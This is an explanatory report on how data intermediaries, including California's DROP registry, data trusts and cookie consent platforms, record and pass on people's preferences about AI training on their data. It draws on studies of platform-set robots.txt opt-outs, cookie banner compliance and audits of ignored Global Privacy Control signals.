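# Trusting intermediaries that hold people's preferences about AI use of their data

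## Who stands between people and AI developers

A data intermediary holds people's preferences about the use of their data and communicates or enforces them towards those who use it. Government opt-out lists, consent services, data trusts and the software behind cookie banners all do this in some form. The need has become more pressing because AI developers train their models on huge collections of text, images and records, much of it copied from the public web. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an intermediary needs to know whether it passes preferences on unchanged and whether those who receive them comply.

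A hypothetical person, Ruth, has family photos on a social network, ten years of posts on a gardening forum and health records in her hospital's online portal. She would let researchers train a diagnostic model on the health records. She has no strong view about the forum posts, and she does not want any model trained on the photos.

### What people want, and why they cannot ask one company at a time

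Surveys suggest that Ruth's reluctance is common, though they measure it crudely. Usercentrics, a company that sells cookie-banner software, surveyed 10,000 internet users in Europe and the United States in July 2025, and 59% were uncomfortable with their data training AI systems, as PPC Land reported. Greenberg, at the news site DIGIT, reported a figure of 61% among UK consumers from the company's 2026 survey. Usercentrics has a stake in such results, and its chief marketing officer told Advanced Television (2026) that organisations that handle consent well "unlock higher opt-in rates". The Pew Research Center, which sells no such software, also found unease. In its survey of 5,119 US adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71% expected more use of AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected the opposite, but this question concerned security, not training. None of these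 surveys measured how many people would refuse if asked about a particular photo and a particular model.

Interviews give a better idea of the instruction people might want to send. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, too few to generalize from. A volunteer moderator knew that developers were training language models on her community's discussions, and thought she could either leave the community or put up with the training. A clinician whom a mental-health company paid to label therapy sessions contributed gladly, and could turn down any session she found too distressing. Ruth, similarly, wants to say yes to one use and no to another.

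She could try telling each developer herself, but she would first have to find out which of them hold her photos. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) points out that scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, happens without notice to the people on those pages. She would then have to follow each company's own procedure. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) includes a social media comment from a person trying to keep private messages out of a platform's AI training. The platform asked for screenshots proving that its models had the person's information, which an outsider can hardly produce.

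Data brokers, companies that sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with, give an idea of how much work it could take to contact every AI developer. According to JD Supra's *A Compliance Wave is Coming*, people who wanted their data deleted used to have to identify each broker, find its deletion page and repeat the process dozens or hundreds of times. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, recounts that reporters caught 35 brokers hiding their deletion pages from Google's search results. California has more than 650 registered brokers, and at ten minutes each, Ruth would need about 108 hours to ask them all. Fewer AI developers may matter to her, but brokers have to register, so a list of them exists, while she has no list of everyone who has scraped the gardening forum.

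### Four kinds of intermediary

An intermediary offers to let Ruth state her preference once. *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship* (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement between suppliers of data, recipients who want to use it, and an intermediary that gives suppliers "some degree of confidence" about that use. Ruth's confidence should depend on whom the intermediary serves, what it holds, and whether it can refuse a company access.

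| Intermediary | Whom it serves | What it holds | Can it refuse access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference registry: a list of instructions that data users can, or must, consult | The people or rightholders on the list | An instruction | No |
| Consent broker: a service for giving, refusing and withdrawing consent towards many companies | The person, at least on paper | An instruction, kept up to date | Only where the company needs consent |
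| Data trust: trustees who manage data, or rights over data, under a duty to the people who benefit | Its beneficiaries | A power to decide, sometimes the data as well | Yes, for whatever it controls |
| Consent management platform (CMP): software that shows a website's cookie banner, stores the answer and passes it to advertisers | The website that buys it | An instruction | No; the website decides what to block |

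California runs a preference registry, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). More than 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October 2026, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. A resident enters identifiers such as an email address and a phone number, and the platform hashes them, turning them into a scrambled code that state staff cannot read. Each data broker hashes its own records in the same way and compares the two sets to find whose records to delete. The registry does not control the data, which the brokers already have. It relies on a state law, the Delete Act, which requires brokers to consult the list at least once every 45 days, as CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* explains.

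DROP can only indirectly help Ruth keep her data out of AI training. Brokers must now disclose whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI, so a deletion may cut off one source of her data. But the legal definition of a broker covers businesses that collect and sell personal information, which excludes a developer that scrapes pages for its own use and doesn't sell the information. DROP's matching would also be hard to apply to scraped data, because brokers file people under email addresses and phone numbers, and a scraped photo of Ruth usually comes with neither.

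A consent broker manages people's permissions for the use of their data and, unlike a data broker, does not sell the data. India's data protection law has a version called a Consent Manager. A consent broker's power depends on the law, so if the law lets a developer go ahead without consent, a refusal recorded with the broker does not stop the developer.

In *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, the data working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, set out how a data trust should work. Members would agree the terms on which others may use their data, and expert trustees would then negotiate and decide on their behalf. The trustees would owe the members a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally in another person's interest and to avoid conflicts with it. This goes further than the neutrality that Verhulst (2025), in *Data Stewardship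 Decoded*, asks of a trusted intermediary, because a trustee takes Ruth's side rather than weighing her interest against the developer's. But calling a body a data trust doesn't settle what it owes its members. Writers on data trusts disagree about whether the fiduciary duty is essential or an extra safeguard on top of a contract, as Powar and colleagues note, and what a trust can legally hold depends on each country's trust law.

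Whether a trust can enforce a refusal also depends on who holds the data. Powar and colleagues describe a range of designs, from intermediaries that hold all the data to those that hold none and only coordinate. A trust that holds Ruth's health records can refuse a developer by not releasing them. If the records stay at the hospital, the trust needs the hospital to respect its decision. A trust cannot withhold forum posts that a scraper copied years ago.

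CMPs matter here mainly because researchers have studied them so much. Like an intermediary for AI training, a CMP turns a person's wish into a signal and sends it to companies they have no direct contact with, so its failures can show how such an intermediary might fail. The comparison is limited because a cookie choice governs tracking on one browser from that visit onwards, while a refusal of AI training has to follow copies of a work or record wherever they have gone.

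### Four legal forms of a preference

No company has to act on Ruth's wish unless the wish takes a form that the law recognises. Four forms matter, and they differ most in what happens if she says nothing.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and it requires a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, explains that a person can withdraw consent at any time and that withdrawing should be as easy as agreeing, but that withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that consent is hard to apply to AI training because nobody can be specific about what a generative model will later produce. Their example is an actor who records their voice for audiobooks, after which a synthetic version of it could be used to endorse a politician. A contract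 could forbid endorsements without anyone foreseeing each one, and the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA has signed agreements that give members some say over their synthetic voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin find it unclear how much protection these agreements provide.

An objection, by contrast, lets the company use the data until the person protests. The GDPR's *Article 21 Right to object* applies, among other cases, where a company relies on its own "legitimate interest" instead of consent. Once the person objects, the company must stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Objections may soon matter more, because EU governments have agreed on a negotiating position that would let developers train on personal data without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reported the October 2026 agreement, which is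 not yet law.

Article 21 leaves it unclear whether an intermediary could object on behalf of thousands of people at once. It requires grounds relating to the person's "particular situation", which is hard to reconcile with one standard refusal for everybody. Yet its fifth paragraph, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, allows people to object by automated means using technical specifications, and that sounds very like a machine-readable opt-out signal.

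California residents can use DROP to have data brokers delete their personal information or otherwise opt out of its sale, as Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* describes. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal, sends each website a request not to sell or share the user's data, which covered businesses in the state must honour. Both address the transfer of data between companies, so they do not cover the social network training its own model on Ruth's photos, which involves no sale.

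Under copyright law, a rights reservation protects works, whether or not they contain personal data. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Paragraph 3 of *Article 4 Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, in the 2019 copyright directive, removes that permission if the rightholder has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. Point 1(c) of *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, to have a policy for identifying and complying with such reservations. *Recital 106* extends this duty to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained.

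In practice the reservation is usually a line in a site's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, or a tag in a page's metadata. Ruth owns the copyright in the photos she took, but the social network writes the robots.txt file. Her sister owns the copyright in the photo she took of Ruth, so Ruth can object to a company processing her image but cannot reserve rights in the photo. That photo may need both an objection from Ruth and a reservation from her sister.

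Whether silence counts as permission also determines who is harmed when an intermediary fails. If the intermediary loses Ruth's consent, the developer lacks permission and should leave her data alone. If it loses any of the other three forms, an objection, an opt-out or a reservation, the developer will keep using her data and only Ruth is harmed.

### Five links that must all hold

An intermediary represents Ruth faithfully if the data user receives and follows her preferences, including any later changes. This requires five links.

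1. Capture: the preference on file is hers. Often somebody else has set it. On Czech and Slovak websites, one platform's default accounts for about three quarters of the opt-outs from AI training, according to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). The check is to find out who set the preference.
2. Recording: the intermediary stores the answer she gave and keeps it. A commenter in *Move Fast and Mend Things* found privacy settings reverting after every major update. Comparing the stored record with the choice tests this link.
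3. Transmission: the answer reaches every company that uses the data, in a form its systems can read and attached to the right data. The same check continues here, by following the recorded choice to the recipients.
4. Obedience: the recipient acts on it. Tools for collecting data are fairly mature, Powar and colleagues found, while technical means of constraining what a recipient does afterwards are scarce, so projects fall back on contracts and manual oversight. The check is whether recipients obey the register, on evidence from outside their own assurances.
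5. Withdrawal: a change of mind travels the same route and takes effect. Checking how people leave an intermediary, and what happens to their data when they do, tests this link.

AI training differs most from advertising when someone withdraws permission. An advertiser that learns Ruth has changed her mind can stop tracking her. A developer can delete her photos from its collection, but they still influence any model it has already trained on them, and Pistilli and Trevelin consider immediate and complete removal nearly impossible, even with retraining. An intermediary can realistically promise her only that no later training run will include the photos.

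Failures also compound across the links. Suppose each of the five links held for 95 out of 100 people, and failures were independent. All five would hold for about 77 people. Real failures probably cluster, which would change the total, but the whole chain can't hold for more people than its weakest link does. A registry wouldn't help Ruth if recipients ignored it, even if its database had no errors.

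Some checks apply to several links. Who pays the intermediary affects how hard it will try at each link, and legal duties determine what happens when it does not try. For a data trust, past pilots show whether trustees have ever used their power to refuse. How members make decisions affects capture, since a vote can commit Ruth to something she opposed. The most demanding check tests the whole chain by entering a known preference at one end and looking for its effect in what the developer does.

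## Check who set the preference

A refusal that reaches an AI developer may not come from anyone who owns the data. For most websites, the shop platform, hosting company or publishing software produces the robots.txt file, and one company can put the same line into thousands of files at once. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Marcin Lawenda measures how often this happens and calls a consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users "delegated consent".

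Suppose the volunteer who runs Ruth's gardening forum rents its software from a company that refuses AI training by default. A developer's crawler finds a clear refusal there, but the volunteer has never opened the settings page. Ruth owns the copyright in her posts but has no access to that page. She also has no strong view about AI training on her posts, so a developer that obeyed the refusal would be following a preference that nobody held.

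### Who writes the opt-outs

In October 2026 Lawenda crawled the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains listed by Common Crawl, a web archive that is the main source of web data for AI training, and 3,445,751 sites responded. Lawenda compared their files to work out who had set each opt-out. A file that matched a platform's template counted as a vendor default if the platform writes the refusal into every customer's file unless the customer changes it, and as a vendor option if the customer has to switch the refusal on. A file that matched no template but was identical, byte for byte, on two or more sites probably came from a plugin or a copied list. The rest counted as individual files, written for one site.

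Lawenda found opt-outs on 45,837 sites, 1.3% of the total, with rates from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendor and hosting defaults set 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, against 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults come from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, assuming none of its shops would have opted out on their own.

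Shoptet lets each shop allow or disallow search, AI answers and AI training separately, or leave any of them unset. By default, it allows search, disallows training and leaves AI answers unset. In archived copies of 25 shops, the line refusing training appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. This suggests that the platform introduced the refusal in a single release, since 23 shopkeepers are unlikely to have made the same decision independently within a few weeks.

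Even the line's wording comes from a vendor. It uses Content Signals, a vocabulary with terms for search, AI input and AI training, which Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, introduced in 2025. Keller (2026) argues in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that infrastructure companies can shape such signals faster than standards bodies or individual publishers. Keller has a stake in this as an editor of a competing vocabulary at the IETF, an internet standards body. By the end of 2025, disagreement at the IETF had cut that draft to two categories, one for training large general models and one for search. Neither vocabulary would let Ruth accept a diagnostic model and refuse an image generator.

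Defaults reach far more sites than optional settings do. The Polish shop platform IdoSell refuses AI crawlers unless the merchant changes a setting, and 95.2% of its 2,558 Polish shops have this refusal in place. Shoptet's refusal appears on 60% to 67% of its Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops. Cloudflare offers a ready-made robots.txt file that refuses AI crawlers, but customers have to switch it on, and in each of the five countries at most 2.1% of the sites it serves use it. Squarespace, a website builder, has a similar optional setting, which 0.19% of its sites use.

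These figures are associations, since nobody assigned shops to platforms at random and IdoSell's merchants may have different preferences than Cloudflare's customers. Lawenda identified platforms from the robots.txt file itself, so a shop that had replaced its platform's file dropped out of that platform's count. This probably makes shops look more likely to keep the defaults than they are. Lawenda also did not ask owners whether they knew about the setting or agreed with it.

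About 1% of Shoptet's shops allow every use, and nearly 40% of its Czech shops have no line. Owners of the shops without a line may have cleared the setting, or the release may never have reached them. If they cleared it, they pay more attention to defaults than the 95% at IdoSell would suggest. The crawl also took place only weeks after the release, too early to tell how many owners will change the setting once they notice it.

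The Slovak figure of 71% is also too high for the country as a whole. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely gets onto its lists. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of those that responded, 4.30% opted out. Defaults set by known vendors accounted for 30% of these opt-outs, and individual files for 47%, though software generates some of those files too. The other four countries have no comparable sample.

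### Asking people directly

An intermediary could avoid defaults by asking each person their preference. Cookie banners do this on most European websites, and experience with them suggests that a question's design can distort the answer almost as badly as a default can.

Field studies by Utz and colleagues in 2019, which Lawenda cites, found that preselected options, nudging and the position of a notice all changed how visitors responded. In 2020 a team including Midas Nouwens found that most notices from consent management platforms failed minimal legal requirements. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) compiled results from 24 earlier studies, including a manual check of 1,000 sites by Utz's team and the 2020 team's automated scan of 10,000. The studies' methods differ too much for precise averages, but roughly 79% of banners had an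 accept button on the first screen and 21% had a reject button there. When accept is the only button in view, a click on it is weak evidence of what the visitor wanted. About 42% of banners also had purposes ticked in advance.

Banners have improved since, but only partly. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 dates between 2018 and 2024. They tested compliance by checking for a reject option, because the GDPR requires refusing to be as easy as accepting. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both accept and reject rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

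The trend is more reliable than the exact level. The automated method caught only about half of the banners that people found by hand, and it missed about a third of the banners that lacked a reject button, so the true share of compliant banners may be lower. A reject option shows only that a visitor could refuse, not that the visitor understood the question or that the site acted on the answer.

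Website owners seem to have driven the improvement. Compliance rose similarly on sites with a CMP and on sites that had built their own banner. Dimova and colleagues reason that if the CMPs had led the change, nearly all of a given provider's banners should have become compliant at some point, which never happened. In May 2021, after writing to the owners, the privacy group noyb filed complaints about 500 websites that used OneTrust, one of the largest CMPs. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. OneTrust's software could produce banners with or without a reject option all along, and the share with one rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% at the end of 2022.

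The choice of CMP still matters. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners had a reject option, compared with 13% of Cookies Consent's and 27% of those that sites had built themselves. Nouwens and colleagues examined 254,148 sites and found that only 15% were minimally compliant and that the CMP explained 18% of the variation. The two studies are compatible because the provider can help predict what a banner looks like even though owners decide when it changes.

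They disagree more sharply about regulators. Nouwens and colleagues found little evidence that guidance and fines had affected compliance. Dimova and colleagues found that compliance across countries correlated with published guidance (0.62) and, more weakly, with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). But countries that care about privacy may simply have both active regulators and better banners. The timing in France is more persuasive, although Toubiana works for the regulator there. Reject buttons spread within months of its sanctions against Google and Meta in December 2021.

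Anyone assessing an intermediary for AI preferences should look at the screen people see on the sites that use it, because customers may have rearranged a question that was fair in the vendor's demonstration. A visitor who clicks the wrong button on one cookie banner will get another banner on the next site, whereas a registry may collect an answer once and pass it on for years, so a slanted question does more lasting damage there. Cookie banners tend to favour acceptance, which the websites that pay for them usually want, while Shoptet and IdoSell favour refusal.

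### Whether a default can count as a decision

Data protection law has settled half of this question. Under the GDPR, neither a box ticked in advance nor continued use of a website counts as consent. Regulators still disagree about less obvious behaviour. Nouwens and colleagues note that the French authority treats closing a cookie banner as a refusal, while the Swedish one does not. A preselected no does little harm where silence already counts as a refusal. But copyright law permits mining unless the rightsholder expressly reserves their rights, and it is doubtful whether someone who never saw a setting has expressly done anything.

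The case for counting the default anyway rests on the people who would never act. If a platform leaves the choice to its customers, about 98% or more of them do nothing, and the law treats them all as willing. That is hard to reconcile with the discomfort that the Usercentrics survey found among internet users, though shop owners are a different group. Lawenda also found that sites on a list of the most popular domains opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, which could mean that mostly those with staff to arrange an opt-out get one. And a developer can add a wrongly excluded work later much more easily than it can remove a wrongly included one from a finished model.

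However, the platform is deciding for people who may want the opposite. A small shop may want AI assistants to recommend its products, and outside the Czech Republic and Slovakia, between a quarter and just over half of the opt-outs cover more than training, often because the file also blocks AI search and assistants. Shoptet's default avoids most of this problem by setting no preference about AI answers. Lawenda adds that a few platforms' defaults could reduce the amount of Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text available for training, which would hurt people who use models in those languages. Recipients may also give less weight to a signal that everyone sends. Earlier privacy signals such as Do Not Track worked only to the extent that recipients accepted them as the user's own choice, and a developer looking for a reason to ignore opt-outs could point to the defaults.

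A German case gives some support for counting the default. The photographer Robert Kneschke sold pictures through a stock agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to the court press release in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). In 2021 LAION, a non-profit association, downloaded a preview of one of his photographs while building a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs for AI training. Kneschke sued, relying on the agency's prohibition.

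In *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), Hamburg's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, attributed the agency's reservation to Kneschke because he had used the agency to market his pictures. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains the court's reasoning that a photographer who sells through a stock agency agrees to let it sell the rights on its own terms. So a person can make a valid reservation through an intermediary they chose, without writing it themselves.

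Kneschke still lost. The agency had written its prohibition in ordinary prose, but the law requires a machine-readable form. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the court took this to mean a form that an automated process could act on with the technology of 2021. The court also held that an exception for scientific research covered the download.

The ruling does not easily extend to a platform's default. The agency held a licence to the photograph, and a company that merely hosts a shop may hold none. The law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* that the court did not need to decide whether authors can rely on opt-outs from third parties without a licence. The court also left open what happens when an agency's policy contradicts the author's wishes, since Kneschke agreed with his agency's policy. This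 second question matters to Ruth because her social network may well prefer to permit training. If joining a platform means adopting its refusal, a developer could argue that it also means adopting its permission.

The ruling is not final. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) says Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to decide on 17 December 2026. In September, however, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) expected the court to refer the case to the EU's top court. Until a court rules on defaults themselves, a cautious developer should obey a default refusal. But anyone trying to learn what owners want should give that refusal very little weight.

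### Three designs and what each signal proves

Lawenda sets out three ways for a platform to handle the setting. It can preselect a refusal and tell owners that it has done so. It can ask during sign-up, as Cloudflare has done with owners of new domains since July 2025. Or it can preselect nothing and leave owners to find the setting. Which answer is good evidence of the owner's preference depends on the design.

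| Design | What a recorded refusal proves | What a recorded permission proves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed default of refusal | The platform refused, and the owner has not reversed it | Somebody changed the setting |
| Question at sign-up | Somebody chose this answer to that question on that day | The same |
| No default | Somebody switched the refusal on | Almost nothing, since most owners never touch the setting |

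As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 shop owners would refuse AI training if they thought about it. If refusal is the default and owners change it as rarely as they do on IdoSell, about 950 shops end up refusing, and at least 650 of those refusals belong to owners who would not have chosen them. If refusal is instead an optional setting that 2.1% switch on, 21 shops refuse. All 21 owners may mean it, but at least 279 others who would have refused are recorded as willing. The default protects nearly everyone who wants protection but is useless as a record of opinion, while the optional setting records a few real choices but leaves most of the owners who want protection without it.

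A question at sign-up could do better on both counts if neither answer is preselected and refusing is no harder than accepting. How much better is unknown, because Cloudflare applies the answers inside its own network. They leave no trace in the files that Lawenda collected, so outsiders cannot count them. A sign-up question also reaches only new customers, while they are trying to get a website running. Owners would give a more considered answer if asked again later, once they have seen what AI services do with their sites.

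The question about Ruth's photos would still go to the wrong person, the volunteer who runs the forum. A registry that deals with Ruth directly can ask her instead, which is an advantage over any setting attached to a website.

A developer who sees only the signal cannot tell these designs apart, because an untouched default and a deliberate refusal can produce the same line. The intermediary therefore has to record who set the preference, on what date, on which version of the screen, and whether an answer was already selected. Lawenda recommends that authorities report vendor defaults separately from individual opt-outs, and a client can ask an intermediary for the same breakdown. The most useful figure is the share of users who have ever changed the preselected answer. If that share is close to zero, the intermediary should be able to produce other evidence that people saw the setting and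 agreed with it, such as a survey of a random sample of its users.

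## Check that a choice is recorded and passed on

A deliberate refusal protects people only if the intermediary stores it correctly and delivers it to the companies it concerns. The best evidence on how often this works comes from consent management platforms (CMPs), because researchers can observe much of what they do in the visitor's browser. There are also many to study. In *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024) found one on more than 40% of European websites.

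### What happens after the click

Suppose Ruth opens her local newspaper's website and clicks "reject" on the cookie banner. The CMP's script records her answer in a consent string, a short line of coded text. In Europe the string usually follows the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a standard from the advertising industry body IAB Europe. *Johnny Can’t Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues) explains that the string lists which of eleven fixed purposes are permitted and which advertising companies may use the data. According to the paper's legal analysis, eight of the purposes require consent, so all eight should be off after Ruth's refusal.

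The CMP stores the string in her browser. Advertisers' scripts on the page can read it by calling a function the CMP provides, and can attach it to the requests they send to their own servers. The string has no protection against tampering, so any company that receives it can alter it.

The string only passes Ruth's answer to advertisers. To enforce the answer, the CMP has to stop tracking scripts from running, which requires the website's help. According to Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, the site's developer must label each tracking script with the category of consent it needs and load the CMP before any other script. If the newspaper adds a video player and forgets the label, the player's tracking script runs regardless of what Ruth chose.

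Global Privacy Control (GPC) passes on a choice more directly. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request, so the signal reaches the newspaper and each advertiser whose server the browser contacts. By November 2025, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey had joined California in requiring businesses to respect the signal, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025).

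CMPs can detect GPC too and write the opt-out into a string of their own. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) explains the older Californian format, which has only four characters. In "1YNN", the 1 is the version, the Y means the site told the visitor about the right to opt out, and the first N means the visitor has not opted out. The last character concerns an industry contract. Once the CMP detects GPC, the string should become "1YYN". A newer format, the Global Privacy Platform string, combines sections for different states and countries.

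### Whether the record matches the answer

In 2020 Matte, Bielova and Santos examined 1,426 European sites with TCF banners to see whether the consent string recorded consent before the visitor had answered or after a refusal. Tang and colleagues summarise the violation rate as 54%, but this figure also includes banners with preselected options, so it overstates how often the stored record was wrong.

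False records of this kind now seem rare on popular sites. Kancherla and colleagues, working from within the EU, tested 281 sites between March and June 2024. After a refusal, the function that advertisers call still returned consent on 3 of 150 sites that used the TCF string, and OneTrust's equivalent function did so on 10 of 164 sites that used its separate format.

Sites had more trouble recording a change of mind. When the researchers accepted all cookies and then withdrew consent, 22 of 136 TCF sites (16%) and 22 of 152 OneTrust sites (14%) still held a record of consent. In most of these cases, the record had not changed. A few sites kept two conflicting records. On the newspaper site freep.com, the function returned a refusal while a cookie in the same browser still contained the old consent, so an advertiser could get either answer depending on which one its script read.

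An intermediary that passes a test using only first-time refusals may still mishandle the choices of people who change their minds. A better test is to enter a yes, change it to a no, and check that every copy of the record a recipient might use shows the no.

### Whether the refusal reaches the advertisers

Companies often did not receive withdrawals that the browser had recorded correctly. Kancherla and colleagues compared the requests the browser sent after acceptance and after withdrawal on the 136 TCF sites. On 101 sites (74%), at least one company that had received the consent did not receive the withdrawal. On 45 of those 101 sites, no company that had received the consent received the withdrawal.

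The 74% may be too high, because companies can learn of a change in ways the researchers could not observe. For example, a script can register with the CMP for updates, or one server can notify another. But on 68 of the 101 sites, companies that had apparently not heard about the withdrawal kept setting cookies. Whether they never received the message or ignored it, the visitor is no better off.

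In California, sites often don't offer the string. Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites from Californian addresses in late 2025. They first visited without opting out, then opted out in later rounds through GPC, through the CMPs' own menus, and by inserting strings that recorded an opt-out. Only 17.6% of the sites offered the older string and 15.4% the newer one, and 82.7% of advertisers never received either.

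Where sites do offer a string, it often fails to respond to GPC. Earlier studies that Aziz and Wilson review found that about half of the sites with the older string did not switch it to an opt-out, and that only 15% set the newer one correctly. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) identified other sites whose strings always recorded an opt-out, whatever the visitor did, because the sites claimed never to sell data. The number of these sites fell from 1,173 to 778 during the study. An auditor who checked one of these strings only once, with GPC on, would wrongly conclude that the site had responded to the signal.

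The 82.7% figure counts companies rather than page views, so a tiny advertiser counts as much as Google. A company that receives no string may also still receive the GPC header. Aziz and Wilson also found that every method of opting out only slightly reduced the loading of advertising material, including invisible tracking images, and this result avoids both problems. They counted only companies that websites list as authorised sellers of their advertising space, plus those companies' other domains. Californian law lets a site keep sharing data with suppliers that have agreed by contract not to use it for themselves, so counting such suppliers would have made compliance look worse than it was.

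### Whether tracking stops

Tang and colleagues tested whether browsers still send cookies that a visitor has rejected. Their program opens a banner's preference menu, rejects everything it can, visits more pages on the site, and compares the cookies the browser sends with the rejected ones. In October 2024 they ran it ten times from each of eight places: Ireland, the United Kingdom, California, Michigan, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and Australia. They found 1,793 popular English-language sites with banners from the consent management platforms they studied, and could analyse the preference menus of 1,312.

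The share of sites that used at least one cookie the visitor had rejected ranged from 81% in Australia to 88% in California. Between 90% and 94% of sites used cookies that were missing from the banner's list, so visitors had no way to reject them. Visitors in the EU and the UK received far fewer cookies than visitors elsewhere, but even in the EU, more than 96% of sites had at least one fault.

The test was strict, since one faulty cookie on any of ten visits was enough to fail a site. The researchers counted only cookies that probably held personal information, such as a tracking identifier. When they repeated a sample of cases by hand, they could reproduce about nine in ten. They caution that what they counted as a fault may not be illegal, because the law allows some uses of data without consent. Even so, a rejection in these tests rarely removed every cookie it should have.

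Jha and colleagues similarly found that more than half of sites with a CMP set possible tracking cookies before the visitor had accepted any. However, their data came from computers in the United States, and European sites may apply looser settings to visitors there, so this is weaker evidence about what visitors in Europe experience.

The audit that drew the most attention came from webXray, a privacy analysis company, in March 2026. PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* reports that webXray loaded 7,634 popular websites from a home internet address in California, once with GPC on and once with it off. With GPC on, 55% of the sites still set advertising cookies. webXray calculated a failure rate for each advertising company by dividing the number of cookies that company set with GPC on by the number it set with GPC off. The rate was 86% for Google, 69% for Meta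 and 50% for Microsoft. Google set 11,021 cookies with GPC on, which implies about 12,800 with it off. MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026) gives slightly different figures, 7,587 sites and 87% for Google.

webXray also tested CMPs that Google certifies. Three providers, which it did not name, failed to stop Google's cookies in 77%, 90% and 91% of cases. They served 1,239, 244 and 182 of the sites respectively, and the audit's estimates of possible fines suggest that the percentages are shares of those sites. All three are well above the overall 55%, but that does not mean that installing a CMP makes tracking worse. Sites without advertising have little reason to buy a CMP and few advertising cookies to set, so they pull the overall figure down. A fair test of the providers would compare their sites with similar ones that carry the same advertising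 and have no CMP.

All three advertising companies rejected the findings. In The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked*, Google called the audit a "fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work" and said it honours opt-outs "provided by advertisers and publishers". Microsoft said GPC stops it from sharing personal data for personalised advertising, but some of its cookies are needed for operational purposes. Meta argued that GPC restricts how companies share data, not how they collect it.

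These objections have some force. Californian law lets people refuse the sale or sharing of their data, but a cookie shows only that a company can recognise the browser again. webXray replies that the Microsoft cookie in question is an advertising tracker that lasts a year. webXray's founder, Timothy Libert, worked on cookie policy at Google and told The Markup, in *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds*, that he had known more about it than anybody else there. His experience gives his view some weight, but it does not show what the companies do with the data today.

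webXray also profits from alarming results. According to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, it sells its tool to lawyers who are looking for privacy violations to sue over, and to businesses that want to check their own compliance. Its general conclusion is credible all the same, because Aziz and Wilson, who are university researchers, used a different measure and also found that opting out changed little. The exact percentages deserve less trust.

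### Why the UK regulator found 979 passes in 1,000

By contrast, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported that 979 of the country's top 1,000 websites had passed its checks by December 2025 (ICO, 2025). It tested whether a site stored advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen, whether rejecting cookies was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site placed advertising cookies without consent.

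Part of the gap comes from when the ICO counted. Its figure uses each site's most recent test, after the regulator had told failing sites what to fix. Only 415 sites (41.5%) passed without intervention, and another 564 passed after the ICO contacted them. The 41.5% is a better comparison with the academic audits, which tested sites without intervening. Tang and colleagues found that 85% of sites ignored at least one rejection when visited from the UK, but they ran their tests in October 2024, before most of the ICO's campaign.

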